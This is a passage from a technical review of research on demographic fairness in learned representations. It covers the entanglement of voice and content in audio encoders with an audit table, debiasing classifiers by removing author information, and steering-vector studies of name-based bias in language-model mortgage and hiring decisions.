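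## Audio models: accent, age and gender in the representation of speech

The theorems so far mostly treat a representation gap as allowing unequal decisions. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) make a stronger claim about audio models in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They argue that when a representation mixes who is speaking with what is being said, outputs that depend on the content must differ between groups.

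The idea that mixing alone can cause unfairness is older. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, proved that even the best possible classifier can violate demographic parity when label and group are independent. Suppose pitch rises by one step if a speaker is excited and by one step if the speaker is a woman, and half of each sex is excited. A classifier that receives only the pitch can label the lowest and highest values correctly, but the middle value could come from a calm woman or an excited man. Whichever label it gives the middle value, it labels women as excited 50 percentage points more often than men. Adding the speaker's sex to the representation would make the decisions fairer, because a classifier could then correct for it and label everyone correctly.

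### A grid of synthetic voices

In ordinary recordings, groups differ in what they say, how they say it and what microphone they use. To separate these differences, Shamsaie and Modarressi had a text-to-speech system read 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful, angry and whispered. The voices combine two genders, three age bands and four accents: General American, Indian, Spanish-accented and Mandarin-accented English. Each voice reads every sentence once in each style, which gives 28,800 recordings.

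Because every voice reads every sentence, any label that depends only on the text has the same base rate in all groups. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on errors is therefore zero, and unequal base rates can't explain a disparity. The drawback is that the groups consist of one synthesiser's imitations of accents and ages.

### Measuring the mixture

The researchers summarise each recording as one vector, $z$, and whiten the vectors, transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. They then find the eight directions that best distinguish the sentences (the semantic subspace) and the eight that best distinguish the voices (the voice subspace).

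Leakage is the overlap between these two subspaces. Let $\theta_1$ be the smallest angle between any semantic direction and any voice direction. Then $\theta_2$ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to $\theta_8$. The peak leakage and the aggregate leakage are

$$\ell = \cos\theta_1, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

Both are 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. For two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a space with 1,024 dimensions, $\Lambda$ would average only 0.008.

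A linear readout gives each recording a score, $w \cdot z$, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The weights $w$ have a total length of 1. The output disparity is the difference between two groups' average scores:

$$D(w) = |w \cdot \Delta|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' mean representations. It is not a difference in decisions or in error rates.

### The average over random readouts

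The first theorem concerns an average. Let $\delta$ be the length of $\Delta$, and let $\rho^2$ be the share of the readout's squared length that lies in the semantic subspace. Draw the semantic part of the readout at random, and draw the direction of $\Delta$ at random from the voice subspace. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(w)^2 \;\ge\; \rho^2\,\delta^2\,\frac{\Lambda}{8},$$

with equality if the readout lies entirely in the semantic subspace. For example, if $\Lambda$ is 0.51, the root-mean-square disparity of such readouts is a quarter of the distance between the group means.

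A trained classifier's weights are chosen to predict a label, so its disparity can be much larger or smaller than the average for randomly drawn weights. For any two groups, there is a readout in the semantic subspace with no disparity. It only has to satisfy $w \cdot \Delta = 0$, which leaves seven of the eight dimensions free. Whether such a readout would be accurate depends on the task.

Real groups also differ in a fixed direction rather than a random one. If the voice directions that leak distinguish men from women, but accents differ in directions that don't leak, $\Lambda$ can be large even though no semantic readout has an accent disparity.

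### The worst case

The second theorem covers every readout of a certain kind, but it assumes that the two groups differ exactly along the voice direction closest to the semantic subspace. Call the matching semantic direction $a$. If a readout's alignment with $a$ is at least $\rho$, meaning that $w \cdot a \ge \rho$, then

$$D(w) \;\ge\; \delta\,\cos(\arccos\rho + \arccos\ell)$$

whenever the two angles in the brackets add up to less than 90°, which is the same as $\rho^2 + \ell^2 > 1$.

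The proof amounts to adding two angles. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the readout is within 26° of $a$. If $\ell$ is 0.74, $a$ is 42° from the direction in which the groups differ. The readout is therefore at most 68° from that direction, so its disparity is at least $\cos 68°$, or 0.37, times $\delta$. If $\rho$ is instead 0.6, the angles add up to 95°, so the readout could be perpendicular to the group difference and have no disparity.

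Shamsaie and Modarressi conclude that under this condition "no probe of accuracy $\rho$ avoids the worst-case floor". But $\rho$ is alignment with one particular direction, not accuracy. A classifier that uses the other seven semantic directions may be very accurate even with an alignment of zero. They report that the condition holds for all the models they audited at $\rho = 0.9$, but they chose that value rather than measuring it on trained classifiers. The conclusion therefore applies to a trained classifier only if the classifier relies heavily on $a$ and the groups differ in the assumed direction.

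### Lower and upper bounds

McNamara and colleagues' upper bound shows that a small representation gap keeps every rule's disparity small. A large gap guarantees only that some rule is unequal, and that rule may be one nobody would use. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, prove a lower bound that likewise guarantees a disparity only for some rule. If a direction in a representation has correlation $r$ with membership of one of two equally large groups, the group averages along it differ by $2|r|$ standard deviations. The readout that produces this disparity is the direction itself, so it is in effect a prediction of group membership.

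To show that a gap forces unfairness in practice, a theorem would have to cover every readout that performs well on its task. The worst-case result comes closer by requiring alignment with a semantic direction, but it depends on the extra assumption about where the groups differ.

### The audit

Shamsaie and Modarressi measured ten publicly available audio encoders. The accent gap below is the difference in how clearly the representation separates the sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best-served and worst-served accent groups. The gender gap is the difference between genders in how clearly it separates speaking styles, on the same scale.

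| Encoder | Purpose | $\Lambda$ | $\ell$ | Accent gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | Transcription | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Transcription | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.089 | 0.031 |
| Voxtral-Mini | Speech understanding | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech understanding | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| WavTokenizer | Compression | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
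| Mimi | Compression | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | General speech | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| emotion2vec | Emotion | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| HuBERT | General speech | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| WavLM | General speech | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.041 | 0.036 |

In all ten, the sentences were clearest in General American, followed by Indian English and then the two second-language accents. Age bands differed less.

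The main result is a correlation of 0.93 between $\Lambda$ and the mean-square disparity of readouts. A high correlation was close to guaranteed, because Shamsaie and Modarressi define the disparity as an average over random directions from the two subspaces, and their own theorem makes that average proportional to $\Lambda$ for semantic readouts. They deny that the result is a tautology, on the grounds that they calculated the disparity from 4,000 readout directions and group differences.

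The accent gap is a better test because no theorem ties it to $\Lambda$. The correlation between the two, calculated from the table, is 0.94. Much of that correlation comes from the contrast between encoders built to process words, which have high values of both, and general speech encoders, which have low values of both. These two types also differ in their training data and objectives. The correlation between $\Lambda$ and the gender gap is −0.43, but the table leaves out leakage between voice and style, which would be more relevant to that gap.

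Some of the reported figures also seem incompatible. In whitened space, each direction has a total variance of 1. The theory assumes that text alone contributes all of it along every semantic direction, which leaves no variance for voice and so rules out leakage. The two theorems still work if text contributes less. But on a balanced grid, the contributions of text and voice can't add up to more than 1, so a representation that separates both very clearly can't have much leakage. For Whisper, the reported shares of variance are 0.86 for text and 0.54 for voice, averaged over the directions that separate each. These shares allow a $\Lambda$ of at most about 0.15, far below the reported 0.51. At least one of these figures is wrong if they all describe the same layer, but they may not, because the researchers searched for layers separately for text, voice and style.

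The researchers also tested two commercial models, whose representations they couldn't inspect, by asking them spoken comprehension questions.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2, correct | gemini-3.1-flash-live, correct |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models made nearly twice as many mistakes with the Mandarin accent as with the American one. This shows unequal performance on a task, but it can't test the theory because nobody measured the leakage. A Google model synthesised the speech, and Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that finding the same pattern in OpenAI's model rules out a quirk of Google's systems. However, bad imitations of accents could also produce the pattern, since they would confuse any listener. Shamsaie and Modarressi say elsewhere that this problem remains,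 although the encoders ranked in nearly the same order on 60 hours of real conversations as on the grid.

### Separating voice from content

The proposed repair, ORCA, leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a small network after it. Three outputs of this network are trained to recognise the text, the voice and the style, with a penalty for using overlapping directions. Each training batch contains the same number of examples from each of the 24 voices.

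The table shows the results for WavLM. The last column is the difference in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served accents in the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus, a collection of real recordings.

| Version | $\Lambda$ | Accent gap | Gap in word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.041 | 12.6 points |
| Full repair | 0.08 | 0.019 | 8.6 points |
| Repair without the overlap penalty | 0.21 | 0.034 | 10.4 points |
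| Repair without balanced batches | 0.10 | 0.029 | Not reported |

The repair cut the word error rate from 28.7% to 23.5% in the worst-served group and from 16.1% to 14.9% in the best-served group, so the gap narrowed without worse results for either. The voices also became slightly easier to tell apart, as their share of variance rose from 0.84 to 0.86. Unlike overall matching, the repair reduced inequality without making the groups harder to distinguish.

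The overlap penalty probably helped, but more than half of the improvement in the word-error gap remained without it. Without balanced batches, leakage was almost as low as in the full repair, but the accent gap was 50% larger. Training also included parts of the labelled real-speech collections, apparently including the Edinburgh one, so some of the benefit may come from training on more accented speech. For Whisper, the repair reduced $\Lambda$ from 0.51 to 0.11 but did not change the transcription system, so its word errors stayed the same.

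### Whether natural speech fits the assumptions

The theorems require groups to differ only in voice, but in natural speech they also differ in content. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, 2024) compared women's and men's recordings in 19 languages and often found different distributions of parts of speech and names, even when people were reading aloud. If one group asks more questions, a perfect question detector gives the groups different average scores even without leakage.

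Accent is also partly tied to the content of speech. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) found that training a network for transcription made gender and age harder to recover from its later layers, while dialect and native-speaker status remained about as easy to recover as before. The paper suggests that dialects and non-native speech differ in pauses, sounds and sometimes words, which a transcription model needs to track.

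Whitening is less of an obstacle, because a researcher can whiten almost any representation. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that raw speech representations scored between about 0 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 means equal variance in every direction. A readout of length 1 in whitened space therefore usually has a different length in the original space, and the theorem's disparities are not in the units of the model's own scores.

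Studies of real speech suggest that voice and content overlap less than the audit implies. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) took one model's representations and removed the directions that distinguish speakers. A probe's error rate rose from 0.45% to 82% for identifying speakers, but only from 25.2% to 25.4% for identifying speech sounds. They studied short slices of sound and did not use whitening, so their results don't directly contradict the reported leakage.

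The restriction to linear readouts is a more serious limit, since many speech systems use a deeper network to turn representations into words. Still, linear readouts can work better for some groups than others in practice. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout for transcription at each layer of several models. Differences between groups appeared from the first layers and were close to their largest at the layers where transcription was best.

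Those differences may have little to do with group averages, the only thing $D(w)$ measures. If two groups have the same mean but one group's representations are more scattered, every linear readout has $D(w) = 0$, yet that group gets more errors. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, looked for both shifted means and greater scatter in the recognition of individual speech sounds. A classifier trained only on children did not work better for them, as it should have if their sounds were merely shifted. Representations of the same sound were more scattered for children than for adults, and for African-American speakers than for white speakers. The researchers conclude that scatter is probably the greater obstacle to fairness, although errors in locating sounds within the recordings may account for some of it.

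Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested the role of averages by adding a constant vector to the representations of a worse-served group. In HuBERT, they moved teenagers' recordings towards those of people in their forties. The share of teenagers' recordings that a probe assigned to the older group rose from 18% to 98%, but the teenagers' word error rate fell by only 0.44 percentage points, compared with an original gap of 9.87. In another model, a shift from male towards female voices raised the corresponding share from 8% to 99.9% and made transcription slightly worse. The largest improvement in 22 selected tests was 0.68 points. However, adding the same vector throughout a recording is crude, and a change limited to the sounds that a model gets wrong might work better.

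## Language models: a large internal difference with equal decisions

Moving the average representation of a group of speakers barely changed that group's word errors. Research on text had already found a similarly weak link between representations and errors. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing information about authors from $Z$ makes a classifier work equally well for every group of authors, as many earlier papers had assumed. Elazar and Goldberg had shown only that the information is hard to remove.

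### Hiding authors from text classifiers

The first task was to label tweets as happy or sad, and the groups were tweets in African American English and tweets in Standard American English. In the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of those in African American English were happy and 80% of the others were sad, so dialect was a useful shortcut for predicting the label, though it did not help on the test tweets. The second task was to predict which of 28 professions a person had from a short online biography, and the groups were men and women.

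Shen and colleagues compared eight training methods, running each five times. Each cell below gives the typical difference between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points, followed by the accuracy of a neural-network probe. The contrastive methods pull together texts with the same label and mix texts from different groups.

| Method | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8, 88% | 14.9, 98% |
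| Erasing what linear probes find | 14.4, 87% | 11.4, 98% |
| Three adversaries | 9.6, 79% | 9.4, 89% |
| Giving the classifier the group, with balanced training | 9.9, 100% | 9.6, 100% |
| Resampling the data | 9.4, 88% | 10.5, 98% |
| Reweighting by each group's loss | 9.9, 86% | 11.6, 97% |
| Contrastive, overall matching | 11.9, 54% | 15.7, 76% |
| Contrastive, within-outcome matching | 15.9, 80% | 14.8, 85% |

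Giving the classifier the author's group equalized true positive rates about as well as any other method, even though $Z$ then revealed the group completely. For the biographies, contrastive overall matching removed the most group information but left the largest gap in true positive rates.

The correlation between hiding the group and having equal true positive rates was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies. To calculate it, Shen and colleagues sorted the methods into five families, fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs, and drew 20,000 random points per family. All of these points come from just eight methods, and a fifth of them come from the method that supplies the group. Without that method, a rough calculation from the published averages gives a correlation of about 0.3 for the tweets, though it is still negative for the biographies. A moderate link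 is therefore possible, at least for the tweets. The results don't contradict the theorem on within-outcome matching, because no method achieved that matching.

### Mortgage applications that differ only in the name

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a language model whose decisions were already equal. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. They used 15 names of each kind. The main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer Google model that anyone can download and inspect.

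A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state for each token at every layer. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma answer "A" for approval or "B" for denial, so the hidden state at the last token before the answer corresponds to $Z$.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It decided differently within only 22 pairs, approving just the White-named applicant in 12 and just the Black-named applicant in 10. If the pairs are independent, a true gap in approval rates of more than about three-quarters of a percentage point is unlikely. Gemma's confidence in its decisions didn't differ significantly by name either.

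The applications are synthetic, so nobody knows who would have repaid. The experiment can therefore test demographic parity and whether changing an applicant's name changes the decision, but not equalized odds or calibration.

### What growth from 0 to 1,200 means

For each layer $l$, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the White-named hidden state from the Black-named one in every pair and averaged the results:

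$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(h^{l}_{i,B} - h^{l}_{i,W}\big).$$

The length of this vector rose from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They describe this as the model amplifying a demographic signal and then suppressing it.

The difference had to start near zero because the last token is the same in both applications. Its hidden state can differ only after the model has brought in information from the name.

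Much of the later growth is probably ordinary too. In models of this type, each layer adds its result to the existing hidden state:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l\big(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1})\big).$$

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the sum gets longer with depth whenever the additions point partly in the same direction as the existing state. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that it often grows by several orders of magnitude. The next layer hardly responds to this growth because it first normalises its input. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the layer's computation depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its size.

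The normalized distance is a better measure because it divides the length of $\mu_l$ by the average length of the two groups' mean hidden states. The vector was about 1% of the size of individual hidden states both at layer 24, where the raw distance begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. A difference of 1,200 thus implies hidden states about 120,000 units long. If they were 10,000 units long at layer 24, the difference there would be about 100, and it could grow twelvefold without changing in relative size. The cosine similarity between paired hidden states, which is 1 for identical directions, also stayed close to 1.

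Even 1% could matter, because much of a hidden state may be common to every mortgage application. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report how $\mu_l$ compares with the difference between approved and denied applications, or how well a probe could recover the group, both of which would be useful to know.

The drop in the last layer is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the model has a "fail-safe" against bias. The software library used in the paper normally applies a final normalisation before returning the last hidden state, which would shrink the hidden states and the difference between them. The paired states also became slightly less aligned in that layer, as measured by cosine similarity.

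Decisions can be equal even when the internal difference remains. The model's preference for approval is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, like the linear readouts in Shamsaie and Modarressi's theorems on forced disparity. If the weights are perpendicular to $\mu_L$, the average preference is the same for both groups, however long $\mu_L$ is.

### Placebo tests

Tripathy and Buckmann checked whether any change of name would produce such a vector by repeating the analysis with pairs in which both names were White-associated or both were Black-associated. The mean differences were much smaller, both in raw length and relative to the hidden states.

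This rules out random variation between names as the main explanation, but it doesn't establish that the vector represents race. Averaging over random pairs within one list cancels out the names' peculiarities, but not the systematic differences between the two lists. Those could include how common the names are, how many tokens they take up, or the social class they suggest. A stronger placebo would compare two lists of White-associated names that differ in one of these ways.

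Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for individual features that respond to race at four layers, and found none. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

### Adding the difference to a hidden state

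To find out whether the difference can affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used a version of the causal test that Du and colleagues described. They replaced $h_l$ with

$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l \pm \alpha\,\mu_l,$$

where plus moves an application towards the Black-named average and minus towards the White-named one. They did this at every second layer, with strengths $\alpha$ from 5 to 40, for 100 randomly selected pairs. The flip rate is the share of decisions that changed.

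| Applications | Original decision | Moved towards | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 White-named | Approve | Black-named average | Almost all flipped at layers 18 to 24 with a strength of 40 |
| 31 Black-named | Approve | White-named average | Few flipped |
| 68 White-named | Deny | Black-named average | Few flipped |
| 69 Black-named | Deny | White-named average | Few flipped |

The effect was therefore limited to one combination. The placebo vectors were much less effective, but they were also shorter, and the researchers don't report scaling them to the same length.

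Tripathy and Buckmann treat the contrast between the first two rows as evidence of asymmetry. But if Gemma simply associated Black names with denial, the second row should show few changes, since moving approved applications towards the White average would make approval more likely. The third row should show few changes for the same reason. The last row is surprising because the same association should have turned denials into approvals. One possible explanation is that most of the denied applications were much further from the cut-off than the approved ones.

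The second row is a control. The push was as long as in the first row but in the opposite direction, and most of the approvals remained. Gemma therefore doesn't deny an application after just any push of that length.

Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions while the difference between its hidden states for the two groups grew with depth. Unlike Gemma, it was most sensitive when the researchers moved the hidden states of Black-named applications towards the White average, and its sensitivity peaked in later layers. The two models could still share a bias. If White-named approvals become denials in one model and Black-named denials become approvals in the other, both models associate White names with approval.

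Decisions were also equal in Llama-3.1-8B, the third model, but the pushes disrupted the model's output. When applied at the sensitive layers, they left "A" and "B" with a combined probability of less than half, although the instructions allowed no other answer.

### Why late pushes did little

Pushes at Gemma's late layers changed few decisions, although $\mu_l$ was longest there. Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the late difference was noise by adding the vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 was enough to flip all 32 White-named approvals at a strength of 10. They conclude that the late difference is still relevant to the decision and that the model has learned not to use it.

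The vector's direction seems to matter at layer 24, but the vector's greater effect there may come from its length. If hidden states at layer 24 were 10,000 units long, as in the earlier example, ten times that layer's own vector would add 1,000 units. Ten times the vector from layer 46 would add 12,000 units, more than the length of the hidden state. Vectors of equal length would have made a better comparison.

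The model may not need to learn to ignore the name information, either. The last token may already contain the decision by the late layers, in which case a change in the name information there would come too late to affect it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that most layers in the second half of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B change the hidden state relatively little.

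### Whether oversized pushes show normal use

The natural size of the difference corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, which Tripathy and Buckmann did not test. At $\alpha = 40$, the push is about 40% as long as the hidden state. If the two are perpendicular, the push turns the hidden state by about 22 degrees, compared with about half a degree for the natural difference.

The original experiment already tests a change of natural size, and does so more completely, because changing the name changes every hidden state, at all layers at once, by exactly the amount it would in normal use. The name change altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, almost equally in both directions.

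A very large push can also trigger computations that never happen in normal use. Suppose a unit in a later layer lowers the chance of approval, but only when its input exceeds 3, and no real application produces an input above 1. A push that raises the input to 5 activates the unit, but the resulting denial is not evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions, including ones based on mean differences, often produce hidden states unlike any that occur naturally. This can be harmless if later layers don't respond to the unnatural part. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models and found that interventions could produce the expected answer through them. The distance between the altered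 state and natural ones was a poor guide to when this had happened.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one kind of intervention, which searched for a new direction after excluding the obvious ones. Liu and Chen's mean-difference pushes went up to a strength of 5, the smallest that Tripathy and Buckmann used, so the low figures are weak evidence that units stay within their normal range at a strength of 40.

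A less disruptive test is to replace part of a model's hidden state with the values from another real applicant. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried this on two small models whose admissions and hiring decisions did differ by the race associated with a name. They searched for a part of the hidden state where this replacement had the same effect on the decision as replacing the name. The effects matched in 74% to 85% of cases. Giving all applicants the average value of that part reduced the inequality by 37% to 57% in Gemma 2B.

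This is better evidence that a model uses group information, but it is imperfect. They replaced 500 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions, which may have contained much besides race, and the method sometimes failed when they changed the prompt's format. Mixing two natural states can also create an unnatural one. For example, if all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside it.

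In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) also studied mortgages, using five models from 2024. When the applications stated the applicant's race, the models quoted Black applicants interest rates that averaged 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher than those for otherwise identical white applicants. Adding a vector for race to the models' hidden states for one group's applications reduced the differences by about a third on average. Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength of the vector on the same applications they used to measure the improvement, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

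### Harmless difference or latent risk

The internal difference in the Gemma results may be harmless. A model that reads a name has to represent it, for example to address a letter correctly, and the mortgage decision didn't depend on the name. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model's internal estimate of a user's expertise varied with race and gender, but the measured property of its answers largely did not.

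Tripathy and Buckmann prefer the other reading, that the difference is a latent risk that tests of decisions alone will miss. They also elicited unequal approvals from Gemma.

The best evidence for a latent risk comes from tests with more realistic prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models to screen job applicants without discriminating. With simple prompts, interview rates were nearly equal. When they added ordinary details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

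Karvonen and Marks then found the direction $u$ that separated the groups' average hidden states in a different set of prompts, and moved every hidden state $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

The gaps fell below 2.5 points. This is much stronger evidence of normal use than a push of 40 times the natural difference, because the midpoint lies between values that the model already produces. Using the midpoint also lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%, while Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B lost less than half a point.

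In hiring, realistic details biased some models, including Gemma-3-12B, in favour of Black candidates. In the mortgage experiment, moving the same model's hidden states towards the average for Black-named applicants produced denials. Both results can be right because hiring and lending are different tasks, but the effect of moving the hidden states was evidently a poor predictor of which group the model would favour elsewhere. A lender would probably learn more by testing the model's decisions on applications as long and varied as its real ones.

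Testing a model's decisions is not enough if someone reuses its internal representations for another purpose. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that some models described people of unclear gender as male even when the models' internal representations leaned female. According to the paper, companies increasingly use such representations for image search, ranking and automated screening, where safeguards on the model's text have no effect.

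However, removing group information is not always safer. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared language models before and after safety training. When the words "black" and "white" could refer to either race or colour, the trained models represented race less often but gave more biased answers. The paper's explanation is that a model that doesn't register that a question concerns race is less likely to activate its safeguards.
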